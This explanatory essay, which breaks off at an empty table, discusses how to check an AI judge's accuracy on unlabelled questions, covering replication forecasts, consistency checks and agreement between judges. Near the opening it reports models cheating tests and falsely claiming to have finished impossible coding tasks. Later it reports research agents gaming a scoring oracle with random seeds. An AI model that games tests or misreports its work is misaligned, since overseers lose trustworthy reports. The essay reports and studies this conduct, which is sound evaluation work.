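AI systems sometimes behave differently on tasks they cannot complete properly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, cites developers' own reports on two models since replaced by newer ones. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues think such behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder.

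One explanation is how models are trained. Developers can penalise wrong answers when a task has a known solution. Otherwise, they often reward answers that human graders approve of, so mistakes that graders tend to miss survive. A judge could therefore be careful on questions like the checkable ones in its training and merely plausible on the rest. However, these figures come from coding, and a model that games a software test will not necessarily misstate the odds that a psychology experiment replicates.

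### What short-term accuracy says about long-term forecasts

Forecasters worry most about the difference in time horizon between tested and untested questions. The AI systems that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench did so on questions that resolve within months, but people would like to ask them about events decades away.

The best-known human evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity over short, medium and long periods. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on those 38 with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

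The track records therefore cannot settle who is right about the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the others, so even a reader who believes that skill carries over from short-term questions to long-term ones has no reason to raise or lower their own.

The tournament compared people's short-term accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, not with the accuracy of those beliefs, which can't yet be known. Equally skilled people can disagree when the evidence is thin, so the result does not show that short-term skill fails to carry over to long-term questions.

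A modest relationship could also have gone unnoticed. If luck accounts for three quarters of the differences between people's scores on 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs would show up as about 0.15, roughly the smallest correlation that can be distinguished from zero with a sample of 169. There was also little skill to detect. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

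The tournament also shows that a bias found in one field may not hold in another. Participants underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks, and domain experts gave 24.6%. But participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Someone who saw only the climate results and lowered every forecast of technical progress to match would have made the AI forecasts worse.

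More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will show whether the people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

A few forecasts are old enough to score. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether particular borders would change. The table gives Brier scores. The constant forecast has an unfair advantage because it uses the true frequency of events, which nobody knew when the forecasts were made.

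| Topic and horizon | Events that happened | Constant forecast | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

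Error rises with the horizon in every column, including the constant forecast's. Part of the rise therefore comes from the questions, since more countries change status in 25 years than in 5. The relevant measure is the margin by which forecasters beat the constant forecast. On nuclear weapons, specialists had no margin at 5 years, but a margin of 0.06 at 10 years and 0.05 at 25. On borders, the margin fell from 0.03 at 5 years to 0.02 at 25, and specialists did no better than anyone else.

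So some people had real skill over 25 years on one topic and very little on the other. A tester who had measured only the nuclear forecasts would have badly misjudged the border forecasts, even though both were about world politics and many of the same people made them.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance, that the nuclear results depend on three countries that changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and that only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists. When they extend the error curves into the future, the nuclear specialists would still beat a forecast of 50% after a century, while the border forecasters would fall to its level shortly after 50 years. Beating 50% is a low bar for rare events, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and the constant forecast never did worse than 0.17.

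One unlucky event could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because it did not happen. If it had happened by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score on the nuclear war questions would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, where lower is better. So a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence about rare disasters, because they hardly ever appear in the record.

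Forecasting websites offer limited evidence about long-range forecasts. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* found only eight questions on Metaculus with forecasts from five years before they resolved. Long-range forecasts also tend to fail together. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points out that the COVID-19 pandemic would have upset predictions made in 2015 on many topics. A hundred long-range forecasts from one year may therefore amount to only a handful of separate tests.

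Comparing different questions can hide the effect of time on accuracy. An analysis by niplav of forecasts on Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record personal predictions, found that long-range questions were no harder to forecast than short-range ones. On any one question, however, early forecasts were generally less accurate than late ones. The long-range questions probably seemed no harder because people choose different things to ask about when the answer is years away.

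### How far ahead AI forecasts have a record

Language models are too new for anyone to have scored their forecasts after 25 years. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) plots the accuracy of AI forecasts on prediction-market questions against the time left before each question resolved, starting with the last three hours. Models and markets both became more accurate as the event approached. Some models beat the market further out but fell behind near the end, when market prices absorbed news faster. These results are useful for comparing forecasters over short periods, but they don't provide a curve that could be extended to decades.

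Training a model only on old text may get around the problem. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on English text from before 1931 in *Introducing talkie*. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured surprise by how low a probability the model assigned to the words in each. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

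The levelling off doesn't show skill at long range, because the model made no forecasts that anyone could mark right or wrong. Part of its surprise may also reflect new vocabulary rather than new events, and some later facts leaked into its training text, including the New Deal and the founding of the United Nations. But if researchers can keep later facts out, they could ask such a model for probabilities of events up to 50 years after its training text ends and score them without waiting.

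### True tasks and training proxies

To describe the general problem, Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which is what one wants the AI to do, from the training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for because people can grade it. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

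The proxy and the true task look closely related, and an AI that learned the proxy might well learn a lot about what makes models honest. But if the existing tests all miss one form of dishonesty, an AI could predict every result correctly and still design experiments that miss it. More proxy questions would not expose this fault, because their answers come from the same tests. Someone has to check separately whether success on the proxy goes with success on the true task. That requires either grading some of the true task or having a theory of generalisation good enough to make grading unnecessary, and no such theory exists yet.

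Some people expect that training on more and more checkable tasks will eventually produce good judgment on uncheckable ones. They point out that models already write well, although nobody has a formula for good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing when they see it, so developers could train for it directly. Writing is therefore poor evidence about tasks on which human graders are systematically wrong.

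The funder's true task is to predict the results of replications that nobody has run, and its proxy is to predict the results of those that other teams have already published. Where people cannot grade any of the true task, Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on substitutes with known answers, such as specialists' questions or research newer than the AI's training data. These substitutes show whether a transfer method works at all, but not whether it works on the true task.

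### From easy questions to hard ones

Experiments on difficulty usually train a model on easy questions and test it on hard ones. They bear on the funder's problem because people can mostly grade only the easier questions, so a judge's skill on the harder ones has to come from something other than human grading of those questions. Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Hase and colleagues reported that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data.

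Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer when they divided questions more finely. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks from the answers of thousands of AI models. In their formula, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. They sorted each benchmark into ten levels, trained a model on one level at a time and tested it on the other nine. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap widened, and in some cases the trained model did worse than before.

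They also found that human ideas of difficulty are a poor guide to what is hard for a model. The number of reasoning steps in a problem correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another. A test that people have ordered from easy to hard may therefore not be in that order for the AI judge.

Training on easier problems sometimes helps with harder ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and found that every method except plain imitation of example answers also improved results on larger ones, though accuracy still fell as problems grew. Changing how a problem was represented reduced accuracy more than making it larger. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), by contrast, found that gains from training on easier problems did not transfer to harder ones, while models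 trained on hard problems could still solve easy ones. Kordi and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, and trained them by imitation, the one method that failed in the planning experiments. Their result is best read as a warning against assuming that gains transfer across a wide gap in difficulty.

Transfer can also fail because the model picks up the wrong lesson. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for getting true answers out of a model on questions that people cannot grade. One method trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, using easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to harder questions. The researchers made the harder questions more realistic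 in three ways:

- They added a feature that stood out more than truth, such as a character in the prompt who agreed with one of the answers.
- They made the training examples lopsided, for instance with 99% harmless computer commands and 1% malicious ones.
- They mixed in political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would express less confidence about them.

No method, with or without easy labels, did reliably well on any of the three. When statements differed in both accuracy and political leaning, most methods sorted them by leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The researchers could see this because they had the labels. Without labels, a funder could not tell from a judge's confident verdicts that it had learned to recognise famous findings instead of sound ones.

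### From weak supervisors to strong models

Besides difficulty, a gap between what people can grade and what they want to know can arise when the AI is more capable than the people grading it. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed studying this with two AI models, using the weaker one in place of the human. They trained a strong model on a weak model's answers, mistakes included, to see whether the student could outperform its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a student at the level of GPT-4 outperformed a teacher at the level of GPT-2, recovering a substantial part of the performance gap between the two models.

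Researchers measure this as the performance gap recovered. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels, the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels has recovered 15 of those 20 points, for a score of 0.75.

Theorists have offered several explanations for how a student can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. For example, it may be able to represent patterns the teacher can't, or its training may stop before it has learned all the teacher's errors. These explanations are less reassuring when the teacher's errors follow a pattern, as human errors often do, because a capable student can learn that pattern too. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students in this research have usually been less accurate than models trained on correct labels, and that bad labels do far more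 damage when the new questions differ from the training questions. It proposes using a model's internal activations to learn which weak labels to trust.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 0.97, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another of their methods worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they had not drawn out the model's preferences well enough, and do not regard the failure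 as fundamental.

The agents could not see the correct labels while searching for methods, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score computed from those labels. Some of them exploited this by trying random seeds until one scored well. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, which has nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. The score of 0.97 therefore shows how well weak supervision can work when the correct labels guide the search, and without those labels nobody would have known which method to keep.

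### Testing the argument before relying on it

The funder can use its own test set to practice predicting accuracy on untested questions from accuracy on tested ones. It sets aside the test questions most like the target questions, predicts the judge's accuracy on them from the remaining questions, and then compares that prediction with the judge's actual accuracy.

To do this for difficulty, the funder needs a measure it can compute for every finding, including those without labels. It can use how far the original result cleared the threshold of statistical significance, since findings close to the threshold are probably harder to call. It can't use Kordi and colleagues' measure, which requires an answer key. The funder sorts the 240 confident verdicts by distance from the threshold into four groups of 60.

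| Original statistical evidence | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 55 of 60 | 92% |
| Strong | 53 of 60 | 88% |
| Moderate | 50 of 60 | 83% |
| Weakest (held out) | 46 of 60 | 77% |

A straight line through the first three groups predicts 79% for the fourth, and the judge scored 77%. The prediction held, but the test was weak, because with only 60 findings the interval around the judge's score runs from 65% to 86%. The test would have clearly revealed a drop to 60%, but it might have missed a drop to 72%. If most of the untested findings have evidence as strong as that in the table, the funder can use the line to estimate the judge's accuracy on them. If many have weaker evidence than any tested finding, the funder would be extending the line past its last point, where accuracy could fall much faster.

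To test transfer across time, the funder should hold out the most recent repeats, which the judge is least likely to have read about. Someone testing a forecaster should ask the same questions at, for example, three years, one year and one month before the answer is known, using only the information available at each date. The tester should plot the forecaster's margin over a base-rate forecast, because raw error can rise with time simply because more events happen. To test transfer across fields, the tester can recalibrate the judge on all fields but one and see how well the correction works on the field left out. Repeating this for each of six fields gives six observations of transfer, however many findings each field contains.

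To test for a change in behaviour, the funder can mix findings with known results among the others, in the same format, so that the wording doesn't mark them as a test. The funder can also add a few questions that nobody could answer, such as one about a study whose description leaves out what the researchers measured. If the judge gives 90% to one of those, its confidence cannot come from the evidence, and the funder should then doubt its 90% on the real findings too.

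## Checking whether the judge's answers fit together

The tests described so far need labels, and the funder has labels for only 300 of its 2,000 findings. A consistency check doesn't need labels. It tests whether the answers to logically related questions can all be right. The funder can run one today for all 2,000 findings, and a forecaster's client can do the same for questions about 2050.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes such checks for systems that outperform the people testing them. For example, a team must survive the group stage to win the football World Cup, so if a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of those numbers is wrong. The tester can tell this without knowing how good the teams are, but can't tell which number is wrong.

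They tried the idea on three tasks:

- **Chess.** Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. The engine Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In about 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5.
- **Forecasting.** GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite missed a total of 100% by more than 20 points on 10.9% of question pairs.
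- **Bail.** In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

The two language models are long out of date, but the chess result still matters because it shows that a system can be better than every human and still contradict itself. Such contradictions can also be so rare that random questions don't reveal them. When Fluri and colleagues searched for chess positions likely to produce contradictions, they found up to nine times as many large ones as they did by random sampling.

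### Rules that probabilities must obey

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea into ten rules. Three of them show how the funder could question its judge about finding 17.

| Rule | Questions to the judge | Answers that fit | Answers that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: a claim and its negation add up to 100% | Will a repeat succeed? Will it not succeed? | 70%, 30% | 70%, 45% |
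| Implication: if A implies B, A cannot be more likely than B | Will it succeed at a strict significance threshold? At the usual one? | 50%, 70% | 75%, 70% |
| Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Will a first repeat succeed? A second, if the first does? Both? | 70%, 80%, 56% | 70%, 80%, 65% |

The questions need careful wording. If the funder asks whether a repeat will "fail", the judge may take "fail" to mean that the repeat will show there is no effect, and then its answers of 70% and 10% don't contradict each other. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write the related questions, then used another model call to reject any that lacked the intended logical form.

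The funder can also check the whole list by asking the judge how many of the 2,000 findings it expects to hold up. That number should equal the sum of the judge's 2,000 probabilities, whether or not the findings are independent. If the probabilities sum to 1,300 but the judge's direct estimate is 900, the two answers differ by 400 findings, or an average of 20 percentage points per finding.

### Measuring a contradiction as a betting profit

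Betting gives a way to measure how serious a contradiction is. Suppose the judge will buy or sell, at its stated probability, a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true. It gives a probability of 0.5 that finding 17 will hold up and 0.6 that it won't. A trader sells it a ticket on each outcome for $1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the trader pays back $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever the repeat shows. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities allows no such guaranteed profit if and only if it is coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced all of them.

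Paleka and colleagues use a version in which the price moves as the trader bets. A trader who moves the price of a claim from f to p gains ln(p/f) if the claim is true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it is false, where a negative number is a loss. In the example, the trader moves the claim to some price p and its negation to 1 − p:

1. If the finding holds up, the two bets together bring ln(p/0.5) + ln(p/0.4).
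2. If it doesn't, they bring ln((1 − p)/0.5) + ln((1 − p)/0.6).
3. The trader can guarantee most by making these two totals equal, which happens at p ≈ 0.449. Both are then about 0.010.

The contradiction therefore scores 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for failing a check. Answers of 0.5 and 0.51 score only 0.0001, so ordinary variation between runs adds little to the score. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but score 0.057.

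### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. The outcomes all became known between May and August 2024, after the forecasting models' training data ended. The researchers built related questions from these, put each one to the forecaster separately, and compared the size of the forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score, a measure of forecasting error. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking forecasters by the size of their contradictions gave the same order as ranking them by Brier score.

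| Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "Or" (either of two events) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule predicted Brier scores well on both sets. It did better than the error rate on the MMLU exam, a measure of general ability, which correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Negation was informative on one set but misleading on the other. The sample of forecasters was small and consisted mostly of variants of a few models, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They also compare forecasters with one another, so even a correlation of 0.92 doesn't show which of a single forecaster's answers are right.

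Even if consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent may not make it more accurate. The betting calculation can repair inconsistent forecasts, for example by replacing 0.5 and 0.6 with 0.449 and 0.551. Paleka and colleagues built a system that wrote related questions, put them to GPT-4o mini and repaired the answers this way, in up to four rounds. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the repair, but not reliably on other rules, and they did not reliably become more accurate.

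The arithmetic helps explain the failure. The repaired pair is certain to beat the original on a logarithmic accuracy score, but only by the trader's profit of 0.01, shared between the two answers. The repair adds no new facts about finding 17.

Fluri and colleagues had a similar problem with a prompt that reduced one kind of inconsistency but increased another. They told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question first, then answer both. Large conflicts between the answers to a question and its opposite fell from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%, but large disagreements between answers to paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

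### Tests on newer models

The models in that study date from 2024. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges, using a separate conversation for each range. They then computed the largest profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, which guarantees a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked. Paleka and colleagues use a different scale. On Andrews and Sarkar's scale, answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a claim and its negation would score 0.05.

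Average profits ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The ranking by coherence nearly matched the ranking by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. That result is weaker because the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, so the models hardly differed in accuracy. It is also possible that the training data of several models included the returns, and memorizing them would make a model look both accurate and coherent.

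In their experiments, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost vanished when the model saw all 14 questions in one request. A judge that sees related questions together can make its answers fit, so their coherence is little evidence of how well its answers fit when it is asked one question at a time. Irrelevant remarks increased incoherence. A note that the user's "gut says the probability is around 70%" was among the most damaging, and even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect. The funder should therefore ask related questions in separate conversations, and include in some of them the sort of stray comment its staff would make.

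Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return 2, 5 and 10 years ahead. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, about four times the next-day figure, with no rise between 2 and 10 years. This is a narrow kind of long-range question, but scoring the model's accuracy on it would have meant waiting years.

Easy checks no longer separate good models from bad. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that most of the models it tested did very well on simple implications and mutually exclusive outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when they added questions about two stocks or two days together. The funder will likely learn more from questions about pairs of findings or pairs of repeats than from another round of negations.

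### Asking the same question many times

A simpler check is to ask the judge the same question several times and see how often it gives the same answer. If the answers vary widely, the verdict depends on chance. Stable answers are harder to interpret. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) shows that taking the most frequent answer removes random error but strengthens any systematic error.

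Suppose finding 17 would not hold up if the study were repeated, but in 60% of its runs the judge predicts that it would. A single run is then wrong 60% of the time, the majority of 11 runs about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 runs about 98% of the time. With more runs, the funder would see increasingly stable support for the wrong verdict.

Mouzouni's remedy is to add labels. With 99 labelled questions and a target of 90%, it works like this:

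1. Ask each labelled question ten times, rank the different answers by how often they appear, and note the rank of the first correct one.
2. Sort the 99 ranks and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 2.
3. For a new question, report the two most frequent answers.

If the new question comes from the same pool as the labelled ones, the rank of its correct answer is equally likely to fall anywhere when all 100 ranks are sorted. The reported set therefore contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time, whatever mistakes the system tends to make. This guarantee holds on average across questions and may not hold for a particular one.

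On a yes-or-no question, a set containing both answers is useless, so the funder would need the top answer alone to be right often enough. Mouzouni's reliability level is the share of top answers that are right, with one added to the number of labels in the denominator as a small correction. If the judge's most frequent verdict were right on 240 of the 300 repeated findings, the level would be 240/301, or just under 80%. In Mouzouni's tests, it ranged from 66.5% for a small model on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on a test of common misconceptions. This estimate depends mostly on the labels, and it applies to the other 1,700 findings only if the 300 resemble a random sample from the same list, which published repeats usually do not.

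### Choosing the labels that fit together best

Consistency can also produce answers instead of testing them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation, which looks for the set of labels that a model finds easiest to predict from one another. It scores a set as

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

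To compute mutual predictability, the method hides each label in turn, asks the model how probable that label is given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. The number α sets how much this counts against contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one sum as correct. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
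2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the examples involved and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on, so that an early mistake does not trap the search.

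Models trained on the resulting labels did almost as well as models trained on correct ones, scoring 77.0% against 78.1% at marking mathematics solutions and 90.9% against 92.0% at recognising common misconceptions. At choosing the better of two chatbot replies, they scored 68.0%, against 65.5% for models trained on human annotators' labels. The method also reached 80% at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues then used the method to train a version of Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it matched a version trained on Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

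The check for contradictions helped less than one might expect. Without it, the method did only moderately worse on misconceptions. But on chatbot replies, the method nearly always failed without the check, because it could make the labels perfectly predictable by giving every example the same one.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that the method could not solve, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance. It finds a distinction that is already salient to the model, which may not be the one the user has in mind. Canavan and colleagues instead tested a related method that takes less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. In their test with a character who agreed with one of the answers, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy on mathematics problems.

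### Where the missing supervision comes from

Surprisingly, a method without labels can match one that has them. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, attribute this to the model's original training on large amounts of text. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole set, and show that internal coherence maximisation optimises a close variant of this quantity.

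In their example, a model gives a 30% probability to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and 17.5% to each of the four combinations of mustard or something else on the burger with ketchup or something else on the chips. For the chips alone, ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise, at 35% against 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair of answers, and therefore the most coherent. Answers that fit together need less information to describe, and the method ranks them higher, much as a scientist prefers a simple theory. Which answers count as simple depends on the text the model learned from.

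Qiu and colleagues analyse training on some labels while penalising complicated sets of answers. They prove that a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases is highest when the model's measure of simplicity matches the process that produced the true answers as closely as possible. They acknowledge that the best lower bound need not give the best results in practice, that they did not compare the approach with rival ones, and that the step from training with some labels to using coherence alone is a conjecture.

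Pursuing coherence too far can also do harm. In their experiment on school mathematics, a small model's accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, but individual runs had peaked at an average of 46% about halfway through. Part of that peak is luck, because the figure averages the best round of each run. Stopping at the right moment would also require some labels.

### Coherent answers can be wrong throughout

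Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question is also coherent, at least under the rules for negation and paraphrase. Any probability the judge gives finding 17 can be part of a coherent set of answers. Logic alone therefore cannot support any particular verdict, and trusting a coherent judge requires some other justification.

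Qiu and colleagues answer that a model trained on a great deal of text will assign low probability to most false but coherent systems of belief, because they conflict with that text. One of their experiments supports this. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems, along with wrong solutions meant to convince. A very small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged each one separately. When the researchers instead measured how much solutions to related problems raised one another's probability, the honest ones scored higher, which suggests that a lie may look plausible alone but fit badly with related claims.

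That reply is weaker when the text is consistently wrong. The funder's judge was probably trained on many of the original papers, along with textbooks and news stories that repeat their conclusions. "All 2,000 findings hold up" fits that material well and contains no contradiction, yet if SCORE is a guide, about half of those verdicts would be wrong. The training text may also have included enough about failed replications for the judge to do better. Only labels can show which influence is stronger, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a model's training is enough to single out the truth.

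### What the funder can conclude from a fail or a pass

A failed check proves an error and gives its minimum size. If the judge gives a 70% chance that finding 17 will hold up and a 50% chance that it won't, the two add to 120% instead of 100%, so at least one is off by 10 points or more. With yes-or-no verdicts, the funder can count contradictions. If the judge says yes to both a claim and its negation in 12 of 100 pairs, at least 12 of its 200 verdicts are wrong, and the true number may be much higher. Similar counting gives a minimum for the errors that several judges share.

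A passed check rules out only the mistakes that would have caused a contradiction. The funder can use its labels to learn whether it can infer anything more from a pass. For example, it could run the checks on the 240 confident verdicts it has already tested, of which 204 were right.

| Result of the checks | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all | 200 | 176 | 88% | 83% to 92% |
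| Failed at least one | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |

Failing the check is a useful warning here, and the funder could send the findings that fail to a specialist or set them aside. Passing raises the estimate only from 85% to 88%. Without labels, the funder would know that some of the 40 findings had contradictory answers, but it could not give any estimate for the other 200.

### Training against the checks

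These relationships hold only while nobody trains the judge to pass the consistency checks. A developer who rewards consistency can get it without any gain in accuracy, as happened with the repaired forecasts, and passing is then only weak evidence that the judge is right.

Training a model to forecast better can also make its answers more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained on the outcomes of past questions. Without any training on the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues, the model's contradictions on them shrank by 15% overall, but its negation errors grew by 46%.

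*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) trained a model directly for consistency by penalizing the trader's profit. Training on labels alone cut the typical negation error from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the penalty cut it to 0.0015. The model trained with the penalty was also more accurate on facts than the control, so rewarding consistency need not reduce accuracy when the training also uses labels. But the paper warns that larger models may look more coherent partly because they are "more confidently degenerate", which its measure cannot distinguish from real coherence.

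Researchers are already proposing to reward forecasters for consistency during training, according to *Revealed Rationality* (2026). The funder should therefore ask the judge's developer whether its training included such rewards, and write new checks instead of relying on published ones. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second AI invent checks that it expects the first to fail. A contradiction on a new check would still prove an error, even if the judge was trained to be consistent.

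## Reading agreement between several AI judges

A judge can be coherent and still wrong throughout, so the funder may want a second opinion. Suppose it asks another company's AI system the same questions, and the two judges give the same yes-or-no verdict on 82% of the findings. That could mean that both are usually right, or that both learned the same mistakes.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

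If judges make their mistakes independently, their agreement rate shows how accurate they are. Let each of two judges be right with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.82.

The equation has two solutions, a = 0.9 and a = 0.1. Two judges that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two judges that are each wrong 90% of the time agree just as often, so the funder has to rule out a = 0.1 on other grounds. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) does this by assuming that more than half of the judges are better than chance.

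With three judges, the method works even if their accuracies differ. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of findings, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If each judge is equally accurate on sound and unsound findings, the calculation runs like this:

1. Double each agreement rate and subtract 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24.
2. Each of these numbers is the product of two judges' skills, where skill means 2a − 1 (0 for a coin toss, 1 for perfection).
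3. Multiply the two numbers that involve A and divide by the third: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is A's skill squared.
4. A's skill is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy 90%. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

The idea goes back at least to Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which estimates how often observers make mistakes in patient records when the true answer isn't available. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates each observer's error rates from it, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) showed in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* how to rank judges from how their answers vary together. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added logical constraints between questions in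 *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, and their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies on four data sets.

Inferring accuracy from agreement can fail badly when judges share errors. Two judges that are each only 75% accurate agree 82% of the time if both are wrong on the same 16% of questions.

| | Independent judges, 90% accurate | Judges with shared errors, 75% accurate |
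|---|---|---|
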